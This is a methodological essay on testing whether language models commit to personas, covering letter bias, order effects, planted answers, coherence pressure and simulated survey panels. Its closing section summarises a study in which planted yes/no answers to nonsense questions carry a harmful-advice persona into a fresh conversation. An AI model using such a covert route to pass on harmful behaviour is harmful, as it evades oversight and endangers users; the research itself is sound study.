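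For any model, the researcher should check that an item's answers also split within each label order, because a model that always chooses A will produce a 50/50 split when the labels are shuffled, with no persona or random sampling behind it. Letter bias can also hide personas. Suppose two items have yes rates of 50% and a correlation of 0.60, but the model then ignores the content half the time and chooses the same letter whenever it does so. With shuffled labels, the correlation falls to $0.5^2 \times 0.60 = 0.15$.

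Newer models show much less of this. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models give way to users, screened its questions with 33 draws each, 12 of them with the options in reverse order. In 82.7% of the combinations of question and model, all 33 answers were the same. Models favoured the first option by only 2.1 percentage points, and it made no difference which letter stood for which verdict. The exception was GPT-5 mini, which favoured the last option by 23.3 points in yes/no questions but the first by 15.8 points when it had to restate its view openly. A bias measured in one format may therefore differ in size, or even direction, in another.

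As with yes/no options, the researcher should choose the direction of a rating scale separately for each item. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the response scale moved the average answer of Phi-3-mini, a small model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every scale were reversed in half the conversations and none in the rest, a shift of that size alone would produce a correlation of 0.11 between ratings with a standard deviation of 0.3.

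Changing the length of the scale also exposes digit copying. A persona that mildly agrees might choose 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. A copied 4 would mean mild agreement on the first scale, neutrality on the second and mild disagreement on the third.

### Asking A before B, and B before A

Question order affects people as well. In September 1997, a Gallup poll asked half its respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, then whether Al Gore was. The other half got the questions in reverse order. Clinton's rating was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second. Gore's was 68% when first and 60% when second.

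A mixture of personas with fixed views predicts no such change. Each of the four combinations of yes and no answers to the two items should make up the same share of conversations in both orders, so comparing these shares tests the mixture directly. With 500 conversations in each order and a yes rate of 34%, the difference between an item's two yes rates has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the comparison will miss small effects.

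The Clinton and Gore data have a further regularity. The share of respondents who gave *different* answers about the two men was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. Define

$$q = P_{AB}(\text{answers differ}) - P_{BA}(\text{answers differ}),$$

where the subscripts give the order of the questions. The statement that $q = 0$ is the QQ equality, short for "quantum question", because psychologists derived it from a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement. According to Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, it held closely in 72 sets of human data, most of them from national surveys.

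The equality is less useful for detecting personas than it might appear, because plain copying satisfies it too. Suppose that, asked alone, item A gets 34% yeses and item B gets 66%, and that the model repeats its first answer half the time and otherwise answers the second item afresh. The two answers differ with probability

$$0.5 \times (0.34 \times 0.34 + 0.66 \times 0.66) = 0.276$$

in either order, so $q$ is exactly zero. Yet each item's yes rate moves by 16 points, to 50%, when it comes second. A researcher who checked only $q$ would miss the copying entirely.

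A nonzero $q$ can help to identify the kind of copying. If the model repeats a yes with probability $r_y$ and a no with probability $r_n$, and the yes rates of the two items asked first are $p_A$ and $p_B$, Kang shows that

$$q = (r_n - r_y)(p_A - p_B).$$

For example, a model that repeats 70% of its yeses but 30% of its noes gives $q = -0.13$ when the yes rates are 66% and 34%. If $q$ follows this formula over many pairs of items, the model probably tends to keep saying yes.

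### An audit with almost nothing to measure

Kang tested the equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from historical surveys, three were copies of these with the names changed, and five were new. Kang read the model's probability for each answer to the first question, wrote each answer into a separate copy of the conversation, and read the probabilities for the answers to the second question in each copy. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability of each combination of answers without sampling.

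Thirteen of the 18 pairs violated the equality. This is weak evidence about how the model handles order, because 17 of the 18 pairs were *saturated*, meaning that at more than half of the points where Kang measured a probability, one answer had over 99%. With a second prompt, which told the model to answer as a survey respondent in a particular year, seven of eight pairs were saturated.

When answers are this close to certain, a single flip has a large effect. In one pair, $q$ changed from −0.01 under the first prompt to −1.00 under the second, so the answers always agreed in one order and always differed in the other. Labels could also cause flips. Swapping the letters changed the verdict on four of the thirteen pairs whose options were labeled A and B. For the Clinton and Gore pair, $q$ was −0.56 with one assignment of letters and +0.92 with the other, so their average, +0.18, is far from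 both.

The QQ equality could also hold when question order had a large effect. For one pair of questions, both answers were yes 39% of the time and no 61% of the time in one order, and both were always no in the other. The two answers never differed from each other in either order, so $q$ was zero.

In a persona test, the model has no split to explain on saturated items under that prompt, but averaging over label assignments can make it look as though there is one. The pilot in fresh conversations should catch most such items, provided the researcher checks the yes rate separately for each label assignment and repeats the check with the final prompt. Kang's audit covers one four-billion-parameter model with reasoning switched off, so it can't show how common saturation is in larger models.

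### Reordering a whole questionnaire

*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026) gives a sense of how large order effects can be in a current model. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered a 36-item media survey in the roles of 1,141 invented Koreans, each with a written biography. For each persona, the model took the survey three times in a fixed order and once in the persona's own random order, giving all 36 answers in one reply each time.

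| Service | Share using it, fixed order | Share using it, random order | Personas whose answer changed between two fixed runs | Between fixed and random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-form video | 33.4% | 60.1% | 13.6% | 32.1% |
| Paid subscriptions | 40.1% | 49.8% | 11.3% | 14.7% |
| Generative AI | 41.1% | 46.9% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| Social networks | 49.5% | 53.2% | 7.1% | 10.5% |
| Metaverse | 1.6% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

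All five shifts were statistically significant, and three other services showed no clear change. The largest difference between any two fixed-order runs was 2.8 points, so the metaverse shift was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Kim and Cho suggest that the short-form question did so badly in the fixed order partly because it came right after questions about streaming and YouTube.

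The repeated fixed runs are the best feature of this design. Without them, the 14.7% of personas who changed their answer on subscriptions would look like a large order effect, but 11.3% changed with no reordering. The results also show that a detailed persona doesn't protect answers from order effects. A persona that the model infers only from a few of its own answers is unlikely to protect them better.

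Randomising the order is still right for a persona test, but it can slightly lower the measured correlation. Suppose that each of two items gets a yes 27 percentage points more often when it comes before the other, which is about the size of the short-form shift. Only one item can come first, so an order that raises the chance of a yes on one item lowers it on the other. This adds a covariance of $-0.27^2/4 = -0.018$, or a correlation of about −0.08 for yes rates near 34%. The researcher can remove this effect by computing the correlation separately for each order and averaging the two.

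Older models differed widely in how sensitive they were to item order. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave models from 2023 and 2024 a 120-item personality questionnaire in one continuous conversation, with the items in random order, grouped by trait, or rotating through the five traits. The profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo hardly changed, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted considerably, especially when items were grouped by trait. Copying the last answer influences a trait score most under grouping, because consecutive items measure the same trait.

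### Avoiding answers already given

Alternation works against copying, so a model that does both could show no correlation at all. The clearest demonstration comes from Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*. They asked eight models from 2024 the same question in 30 fresh conversations, then in 30 consecutive turns of one conversation, and repeated this ten times for each of 36 questions. They shuffled the answer options every time. The B-score of an answer $a$ is

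$$B(a) = P_{\text{fresh}}(a) - P_{\text{consecutive}}(a),$$

the share of fresh conversations with that answer minus its share of the consecutive turns.

When Vo and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random digit, it chose 7 in about 70% of fresh conversations. When they asked repeatedly in one conversation, it chose each digit about 10% of the time. For random choices among four options, GPT-4o's most common answer fell from 77% of fresh conversations to 29% of consecutive turns, but for questions about its preferences, it fell only from 89% to 68%. Across all eight models, the average B-score of the favourite answer was 0.41 for random choices and 0.27 for preferences.

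The wording of the request affected GPT-4o's answers even when the options were identical. In fresh conversations, it favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump both when asked to vote and when asked to pick one at random. When asked repeatedly in one conversation, it kept voting for Biden almost every time, but its random picks were split about evenly.

Vo and colleagues interpret a high B-score as a sign of bias and a score near zero as a possible sign of a real preference. The difference may instead reflect how the model interprets the task. A request for 30 random digits calls for a varied list, so answering 7 in every turn would be a poor response. Asking for a favourite digit 30 times doesn't call for variety, although the repetition can suggest that the first answer was unsatisfactory. An extra condition could test for this effect by repeating the question and deleting the model's earlier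 answers, leaving only the user's earlier questions in the conversation.

The shares alone also don't show whether the model drew its answers independently and evenly or deliberately balanced them. With four options, either would give each option 25% of the turns on average, but balancing would make the counts vary less between conversations. Over 30 independent, even draws, an option's count has a standard deviation of 2.4, and a model that balances its answers would have a smaller one.

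Control questions about notebook colours or locker numbers resemble requests for a random choice more than questions about preferences, so they are the items most likely to make the model alternate its answers. Zero or negative correlations among the controls would therefore not prove that copying is absent from the main items, which the model may treat differently. The reverse-keyed items are a better check because they test for copying on the main items.

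### Planting an answer

A more direct way to measure the influence of an answer is to write it into the conversation. The experimenter puts a yes in the model's turn in half the conversations and a no in the rest, then compares the answers to the next item. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two yes rates, the inter-item correlation in ordinary conversations is

$$\phi = \Delta \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{p_2(1-p_2)}},$$

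where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the items' yes rates in that order. In the two-persona example, the yes rate on the second item is 73.5% after a yes and 13.6% after a no, so $\Delta$ and $\phi$ are both 0.60.

This formula works because a model's next answer depends only on the text before it, so the probabilities are the same whether the model generated the first "yes" or the researcher planted it. Planting is therefore an efficient way to study rare answers. If only 5% of 1,000 ordinary conversations begin with a yes, the estimate of $\Delta$ is limited by those 50 conversations and has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Planting 500 yeses and 500 noes reduces the standard error to about 3 points. With an open model, the researcher can read both probabilities directly, without sampling.

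For the same reason, a consistent follow-up to a planted answer doesn't show that the model would ever have given that answer itself. Researchers also can't learn whether an answer was the model's own by copying a finished conversation into a new session and watching how it continues, because the new session has the same text and therefore the same probabilities for what comes next.

Longer planted answers can differ in style from the model's own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that chat models were more certain about what to write next after text they had generated than after text from other models, even when all the models played the same persona. This doesn't contradict the rule, because the texts were different. But a researcher who plants sentences should take them from the same model's replies in other conversations instead of writing them by hand.

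In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) planted one-word answers in 22 open models, using 3,600 pairs of questions such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?". Armstrong measured the *coupling*, which is the change in the log-odds of a yes to the second question when the first answer changes from no to yes. For example, a coupling of 1 would raise the rate of yes answers from 24% to 46%.

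Not all the couplings were positive, so the models were not simply repeating themselves. Armstrong recorded how each model's internal values changed when the answer to a question was yes instead of no. If two questions produced similar changes, a yes to one tended to raise the chance of a yes to the other. The rank correlation between this similarity and the coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models, and remained positive after Armstrong accounted for similar wording. So at least part of the influence depends on what the two questions are about.

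Armstrong also found one internal direction per model that carried most of the effect. Removing it left at most 17% of the coupling. This test can't separate copying from a persona, because the two conversations differ only in the planted word. A model that inferred a persona from the first answer would have to infer it from that word, so removing the word's influence would remove both the copying and the inferred persona.

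The same experiment suggests caution about Kang's audit, because order effects in the model Kang used, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, may not generalize to other models. In most instruction-tuned models, pushing the internal values in the "yes" direction made a later yes more likely for at least half the questions. In Kang's model, it made a later yes less likely for 96% of them, and changing the system prompt alone could reverse the direction of the effect.

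### Planting a pattern

Sandhan and colleagues found that their models chose option (c), "neither accurate nor inaccurate", for only two or three of 120 items. When the researchers replaced every earlier answer in the conversation with (c), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose it for 30 to 35 items, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it every time. The researchers conclude that Gemini and Llama answer purely from the conversation, while the GPT models also draw on a personality of their own.

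The result shows a strong influence, but not what kind. A person who is neutral about everything would also answer (c) throughout, so a model that inferred such a persona would behave just like one that copied the letter. Planting the letter and the meaning separately would tell them apart. Using the specimen questionnaire, with its personas that prefer novelty or familiarity, a researcher could run these conditions:

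| Planted answers to earlier items | Letter copying predicts for the next item | A persona predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Always B, with B standing for novelty on half the items | More Bs | No shift towards novelty |
| Always the novel option, under A and B equally often | No shift towards either letter | More novel choices |
| Always the novel option, always under B | More Bs | More novel choices |

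The researcher should randomly assign the next item's labels in every condition. The last row has the same flaw as the original experiment unless the researcher scores the letter and the meaning separately. A shift in the second condition rules out letter copying, but the model might still be making its answer consistent with its earlier ones.

### Hidden reasoning

A planted answer has no reasoning text before it. Kang and Armstrong both switched reasoning off, so their planted conversations match what the models would have produced. Planted conversations also match if a service deletes the reasoning after each turn. If the service keeps it, an ordinary conversation contains a passage of reasoning before the "yes" that the planted one lacks, so the probabilities of the two texts can differ.

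In that case, planting measures the influence of the visible answer alone. Comparing the correlation implied by planting with the correlation in ordinary conversations gives a rough estimate of how much the reasoning adds. If the ordinary correlation is 0.50 and planting implies only 0.20, most of the correlation probably comes from the reasoning. The estimate is rough because the model would normally reason first, so a bare answer is unusual text.

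If the model reasons before its second answer, the reasoning may mention the planted answer, and perhaps treat it as a mistake to correct. The effect still comes from planting, but the researcher can no longer read the chance of a yes from a single set of probabilities and has to estimate it from many complete replies. Where the provider shows the reasoning, reading some of it can reveal whether the model detected anything odd.

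### Giving the answers to someone else

The experimenter can also attribute the same earlier answers to another person. For instance, the user's message could list a stranger's answers to the first nine items and then ask the model for its own answer to the tenth. If the earlier answers affect the tenth as strongly as before, the model is probably continuing a pattern regardless of who gave the answers. If the effect mostly disappears, it depends on the answers being in the model's own turns, as we would expect from a persona or a tendency to stay consistent.

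It also helps to ask the model to predict the stranger's tenth answer. This shows how much the model can infer about a persona from the nine answers when that is explicitly the task. If it can't predict the stranger's answer, it is unlikely to be inferring a persona when the same answers appear in its own turns.

Anchoring can also occur in prediction tasks. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave language models another model's answer to a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up. They measured anchoring as the share of predictions that repeated the first answer. Showing the other model's explanation usually reduced this share. For GPT-4's wrong answers, the reduction was 20 to 30 percentage points when a language model had written the follow-up, and at most 15 points when the follow-up was built by other methods.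 Some repetition is correct because the two answers are often the same, so the share is more useful for comparing conditions than for measuring anchoring on its own.

The comparison between speakers works only if the model keeps track of who wrote what. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports a test in which models had to identify whether the previous message came from the assistant, the user or the system, with the options in different orders. To pass, a model had to answer "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for its own messages than for anyone else's. Only seven of 25 models passed. A model that fails may respond the same way to its own answers and a stranger's because it has confused the speakers, so the researcher should run this test first.

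## Ruling out pressure to be coherent

Coherence pressure, the pull towards answers that agree in meaning with earlier ones, is harder to detect than copying. Suppose a model has recommended an unfamiliar dish and this pressure shapes its later answers. It will also recommend the new holiday destination, answer no when the item is reverse-keyed, and choose the option consistent with its first answer, whichever letter labels it. These answers would pass all the controls for copying and so be counted as evidence of a persona.

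### Logic, stereotypes and the interviewer

Some answers are correlated because one implies the other. Recommending the unfamiliar dish rules out recommending the old favourite, so a model that only avoids contradictions will give opposite answers to those two questions, while its other answers will be uncorrelated. A model can avoid contradictions without having settled on a choice, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in the number game run by Luo and colleagues.

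Other answers agree because the model has learned a stereotype about which opinions go together. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025), a study of assigned personas, has an example in its title. Being an economist doesn't imply being introverted, but a model that associates the two could link its answers about them.

Stereotypes are difficult to separate from personas because both draw on knowledge of which opinions tend to go together. A model that exaggerates these links produces a caricature, but its answers can still follow a stable pattern. Stereotyping therefore casts more doubt on whether the persona resembles a real person than on whether the model commits to it.

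Follow-up questions can also put pressure on the model to be coherent. If the interviewer asks "Why?" after the first answer, the model may reply that new experiences make life interesting, and that reply can influence its answers to every later question about novelty. Challenges have an effect too, though they may lead the model to change its answer instead of defending it. *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses eight challenges to correct answers, including "Are you sure?", a claim of expertise and a plain insult, either repeating one for several rounds or using all eight in random order. In the main run of a persona test, each user turn should contain only the next item, with no challenges or requests for reasons.

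Training can add to the pressure. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for consistency between answers, because ordinary training scores each answer separately. Their objective is to maximise

$$E[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)],$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are related inputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the model's answers, and $\phi$ is higher when the answers fit together.

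The effect of rewarding matching answers on a persona test depends on the inputs. If the inputs are two wordings of a question in separate conversations, and the model answers yes to each with probability $p$, the answers match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This is 55% when $p$ is 34%, and reaches 100% only when $p$ is 0 or 1. Rewarding these matches would therefore remove the split answers that the test is meant to explain. If the second input, $x_2$, instead includes the first question and its answer, the same objective rewards agreement within a conversation, whether or not a persona causes it.

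*Incoherent Values?* (Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) varied the details of forced choices and found significant incoherence in even the most capable models. Models were less incoherent when they had time to reason, so a persona test should include runs with reasoning on and off where the model allows it. If answers correlate more strongly when reasoning is on, the increase could come from a deliberate effort to make them agree with each other.

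### Grading the pairs

A researcher can see how far the agreement extends by grading each pair of items before collecting data. The specimen questionnaire has examples of several grades.

| Grade | Example | How one answer bears on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Implied | Choosing an unfamiliar dish; sticking with an old favourite | One answer contradicts the other |
| Close | Choosing an unfamiliar dish; returning to a favourite holiday place | Same preference, in two kinds of leisure |
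| Distant | Rereading a beloved novel; moving to an unfamiliar field of work | Same preference, but with very different stakes |
| Unrelated | Choosing an unfamiliar dish; preferring locker 48 | No obvious connection |

People or a different model should grade the item pairs, and the grades should not be based on the correlations under study. The raters can judge whether a reasonable person could give both answers, which measures implication. They can also estimate how many of 100 people who said yes to the first item would say yes to the second, which measures expected association. If the correlation is 0.90 for implied pairs and zero for the rest, the model only avoids contradictions. If it is still 0.30 for distant pairs, logic can't explain the correlation.

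Survey data can help show when the model is following a stereotype, because people's guesses about which opinions go together are often wrong. Suppose raters expect 80 of the 100 people to say yes to the second item, but the real figure is 60, the same as among everyone else. If the model's answers to those items correlate, it is probably following the stereotype. A correlation that exists among real people but that raters don't expect is more informative, because it is unlikely to come from a familiar stereotype.

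A model that infers a persona should combine weak clues from many answers, whereas a model that only avoids inconsistencies between individual answers may use just the most closely related earlier one. Suppose two personas are equally common, and one prefers novelty on 70% of items and the other on 30%. After one novel answer, the chance of another is 58%. After five, it is 69%, because the novelty-loving persona is then almost certain. If the model considered only the closest earlier answer, the chance would stay at 58%. With many items, the researcher can test this by holding the closest answer fixed and checking whether the others still improve the prediction.

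### Changing the instructions

The researcher can also run the questionnaire with three prompts. One doesn't mention consistency, another asks the model to keep its answers consistent, and the third asks it to answer each question without regard to earlier answers. As with any change of wording, the researcher needs to analyze the conversations under each prompt separately.

A persona's correlations should mostly remain under the third prompt, which asks the model to treat each question afresh, because a person who does this is still the same person. Suppose the average correlation between distant items is 0.30 with no mention of consistency, 0.33 when the model is asked to be consistent, and 0.28 when it is asked to answer afresh. A deliberate effort to be consistent would then explain little of the correlation. If the figures were 0.30, 0.70 and 0.03, it would probably explain most of it.

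The third prompt may have no effect, which the implied pair can be used to check. If each persona chooses its preferred option 80% of the time and answers each item independently, it would recommend both the unfamiliar dish and the old favourite in $0.8 \times 0.2 = 16\%$ of conversations. A model that avoids contradictions would almost never recommend both. If this figure rises from near zero towards 16% under the third prompt, the model has stopped avoiding contradictions, and any remaining correlation between distant items is more convincing evidence of a persona.

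The instruction can be "Answer as if you had never seen the other questions," which keeps the same speaker. It should not be "answer each question as a different person would," because that tells the model to drop its persona.

### Orderly answers on an arbitrary start

People also give answers that are consistent with each other but start from an arbitrary number. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they ranked the two consistently despite having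 little idea what either was worth in dollars.

In another of their experiments, 90 students first answered a single hypothetical question that mentioned a random amount, again taken from their social security number. They then named the payment they would require to listen to an unpleasant noise for 100, 300 or 600 seconds. Students with higher numbers required $5.76 on average and those with lower numbers $3.55, and both groups required more for longer noises.

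The order of the noises shows how the first answer constrained the rest. Students required $5.16 for the 600-second noise when it came first and $7.15 when it came last, after two shorter noises. They required $3.78 for the 100-second noise when it came first and $2.01 when it came last. The first price didn't depend much on duration, but students then adjusted from it sensibly, requiring more for longer noises and less for shorter ones.

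An economist who saw only the later prices could conclude that each student placed a stable value on silence. Ariely and colleagues call this an "illusion of order". A language model might produce the same illusion by drawing its first answer at random and keeping later answers consistent with it.

But the students' coherence had limits. At the end, they ranked the noise among eleven annoyances, such as missing a bus or running out of toothpaste, and the random number had no detectable effect on the ranking. A person who really found the noise much worse than others did would charge more and rank it higher. Grading pairs of items tests a model in the same way, by checking whether the agreement between its answers extends to other kinds of question.

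Later research suggests that random numbers affect prices less than these experiments imply. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found a moderate effect. But Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that one reported failure to replicate Ariely and colleagues was consistent with the original results. For a persona test, the experiments matter mainly because they show that orderly answers need not come from a preexisting preference.

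### Planting a rare first answer

The closest equivalent for a language model is to plant a first answer that it rarely gives. An item that the pilot rejected as too lopsided can be useful here. Suppose the model advises leaving a secure job in only about 5% of fresh conversations. Those answers could come from a rare adventurous persona or from occasional noise in a cautious one.

Suppose 5% of conversations follow the adventurous persona, which advises leaving 90% of the time, and the rest follow a cautious persona, which does so 1% of the time. After a planted yes, the chance that the adventurous persona is speaking rises from 5% to 83%. Suppose also that the adventurous persona recommends moving to an unfamiliar city 80% of the time and the cautious one 30%. The yes rate on that item then rises from 33% to 71%. If the rare yes was just noise, the rate stays at 33%.

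Pressure to agree with the planted answer about career could also raise the rate for moving to a new city, since both questions are about major changes. The researcher should therefore also test less related choices, such as restaurants and novels. If the shift appears only in major life decisions, the model could be keeping similar answers consistent, or it could have a persona that is adventurous only about such decisions. Only a shift that extends to everyday choices like restaurants suggests a general taste for novelty.

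Planting two conflicting answers is more revealing. In half the conversations, the model has recommended the new job and then the familiar restaurant, and in the other half the order is reversed. A model that infers a persona should reach the same conclusion either way, because the evidence is the same. A model that copies will lean towards the last answer, and one that builds on its first commitment will lean towards the first.

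Ariely and colleagues used this logic in an experiment with 44 students and three different noises. One group saw hypothetical payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order, and the other saw them in reverse. By the third noise, both groups had seen the same three amounts, but the group that started at 90 cents required 63 cents and the group that started at 10 cents required 45. The first amount influenced the students more than the most recent one, which would not have happened if they had treated all three as equally good information.

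### People as a benchmark

Human answers to the same items show how strongly real people's opinions correlate. The researcher computes the correlations across respondents the same way as across conversations, then divides the model's average correlation by the human average. Splitting the respondents into two random halves shows how far the ratio can move by chance.

The ratio doesn't measure commitment, because a model that commits to its personas can exceed the human figure if they are caricatures, or match it if they are loosely organised. Human respondents are also under pressure to be coherent, because they remember what they have already said. A high ratio still means that something, whether stereotypes or an effort to be consistent, is making the model's answers fit together more tightly than people's do.

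Noise complicates the comparison. If the same person's answers to item $i$ at two different times have a correlation of $R_i$, called the retest reliability, then the correlation observed between two items is approximately

$$r_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\sqrt{R_i R_j},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between people's underlying tendencies. With a reliability of 0.70 on both items and an underlying correlation of 0.50, the observed correlation is 0.35. A simulated public with a reliability of only 0.35 could also show a correlation of 0.35, but its underlying correlation would have to be 1. The observed figures match, yet every simulated person would follow the same line on both issues and answer erratically around it.

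### Simulated voters who agree with themselves too much

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found this problem in simulated survey respondents. They start from the political scientist Philip Converse's argument that most people's opinions on different issues are only loosely connected, and that consistent ideologies are found mainly among the politically engaged.

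They used three US surveys. In the first, 622 people answered questions about five areas of policy, such as climate and veterans' care, and most answered them again ten days later. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey, with 856 respondents, and the third covered federal spending, with 1,284. They reserved half of each survey for testing. For each respondent in that half, they gave a model a profile with the person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and had it answer as that person.

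The table gives the simulated results as multiples of the human ones. The diversity instruction told the model that real people often hold mixed views that don't follow a party line.

| Model and survey | Correlation between different issues | Same, with diversity instruction | Spread of opinion within parties | Share of variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, policy | 1.73 | 1.53 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
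| Qwen3.8-27B, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 2.24 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, spending | 1.58 | 1.34 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, policy | 2.80 | 2.69 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 2.81 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, spending | 2.04 | 1.90 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, policy | 4.65 | 4.10 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

Simulated people's opinions on different issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Two human samples differed by at most 8% on this measure. Knowing a simulated person's party was nearly enough to predict their other answers. The diversity instruction lowered the correlations by at most about 15%, and it made opinions within each party even more uniform.

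Pressure to be coherent can't explain these correlations for the two open models, Qwen and Gemma. Each prompt contained only the profile and one question, and Bang and colleagues drew each answer separately from the model's probabilities for the answer options, so no answer could influence another. The excess correlation must come from the persona prompt and from what the models associate with labels such as "strong Republican".

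GPT-6.1-Sol, by contrast, answered all of a respondent's items in one reply, so its ratio of 4.65 could partly reflect the influence of its own earlier answers. Comparing it with Qwen and Gemma can't show how much, because it is also a different model. Giving GPT-6.1-Sol the same profiles with one question per session would separate the effect of earlier answers from the difference between models.

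### Lower correlations at the cost of reliability

A simulated public can reach the human level of correlation by answering more randomly. Bang and colleagues tested this with several common remedies, including a higher temperature and invented life stories. They measured reliability as the share of variation in answers that comes from differences between simulated people, then divided it by the human retest correlation. They also computed a correlation error, the distance between the full sets of simulated and human correlations.

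The next table shows Qwen's results on the policy survey. In every row, Bang and colleagues adjusted the answers so that the totals within each party matched human results. "Sharpened" means they made each simulated person's most likely answers even more likely, as a lower temperature would.

| Simulated respondents | Correlation between issues, relative to people | Reliability, relative to people | Correlation error |
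|---|---|---|---|
| A second sample of people | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Profile only | 1.21 | 0.52 | 1.65 |
| Profile, higher temperature | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.48 |
| Profile and life story | 1.02 | 0.43 | 1.46 |
| Profile only, sharpened | 1.66 | 0.94 | 2.54 |
| Profile and life story, sharpened | 1.65 | 0.99 | 2.29 |
| Latent-Predisposition Personas | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.68 |

With life stories, the correlation was almost equal to the human one, but the simulated people were less than half as reliable as real ones. Sharpening their answers restored the reliability but also brought back the excess correlation. On Qwen, the remedies that scored best would also make a repeated survey misleading, because the simulated respondents moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, compared with 8.1% for real respondents over ten days.

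The last row shows the method Bang and colleagues propose. It gives each simulated person a level of political engagement, priorities among six values, and stable departures from the party line on named issues. For example, a liberal Democrat might be noticeably more conservative than similar people on taxes. Less engaged people depart from the party line more often. The method then sharpens the answers, so that each person answers consistently but differs from others in the same party.

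When they compared all the methods at 90% of human reliability, their method had the lowest correlation error for both open models on all three surveys. For Qwen on the policy survey, the error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative. For Gemma on the spending survey, the margin was small, at 0.54 against 0.60. A control with irrelevant details about hobbies and routines did much worse on the policy survey, so a longer description alone doesn't explain the gain.

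The method helped only partly elsewhere. With GPT-6.1-Sol, it did better than the alternatives when the adjustment used only overall survey totals, but worse than the best of them when the adjustment used totals for each party. The simulated people also overreacted to news-style messages about spending. The average effect was 0.10 standard deviations among real people, 0.64 for Qwen with profiles only, and 0.39 to 0.48 with the new method.

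In one check relevant to how far a persona spreads, they described a person's departures from the party line on climate, financial regulation and infrastructure, but not on veterans' care or taxes. On Qwen, the correlation of the two undescribed issues with the others was still 1.53 times that among people, almost the same as the 1.55 without any described departures. Apparently, the model did not infer that someone who breaks with the party on three issues might do so on a fourth. The model's own answers could have a different effect from descriptions in the prompt.

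A persona test also needs a measure of reliability, but if the researcher asks an item twice in one conversation, the model may copy its first answer. The researcher can avoid this by duplicating the conversation just before the item and sampling one answer in each branch. The correlation between these paired answers, across many conversations, shows how much the preceding text determines the answer. If this reliability is low, a weak correlation between different items may reflect erratic answers rather than loosely organised personas.

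### Nonsense questions

Using questions with no sensible connection to the rest of the test would seem to rule out both logic and stereotypes as explanations for correlated answers. In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Feng and Radmard (2025) used questions such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" and found that yes/no answers to them could carry a persona's influence into a new conversation.

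A longer summary by Radmard (2025) describes the procedure:

1. A prompt gives the model either a safe persona or one that gives harmful advice in a single area, such as medicine.
2. The model answers questions in that area, then the nonsense questions, while the experimenters record how strongly it leans towards yes or no on each.
3. They select the nonsense questions that best distinguish the two personas and pair each with the answer that one of the personas favours more than the other does.
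4. They put these questions and answers into a new conversation, without the persona prompt or the advice.
5. They measure whether the model now assigns more probability to harmful advice than it does after the same questions with random answers.

In most cases, answers taken from the harmful persona made harmful advice more likely. With Mistral Small 24B, the effect extended from one area of advice to others. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were less consistent. The planted answers had little effect on its financial advice, and only those collected after medical advice affected every area.

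The experiment largely rules out pressure to be coherent. A statement about teaspoons doesn't imply anything about medicine, few people hold stereotypes about it, and no interviewer asks the model to be consistent. The questions are also the same in both conditions, so only the yes/no answers can cause a difference between them.

The answer to the teaspoon question may still be meaningfully linked to the advice, however. The sensible answer is no, so a yes could mark the speaker as careless, playful or dishonest, and a model could reasonably expect worse advice from such a speaker. This is plausible because *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) reports that training a model on untruthful answers made it less truthful on factually unrelated questions. Inferring a dishonest speaker would count as inferring a persona, but the nonsense would then carry meaning.

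If the selected answers for one persona contain more yeses than the random ones, a general effect of saying yes might also explain part of the result. Shuffling the selected answers among the questions would keep the number of yeses but remove the rest of the pattern.

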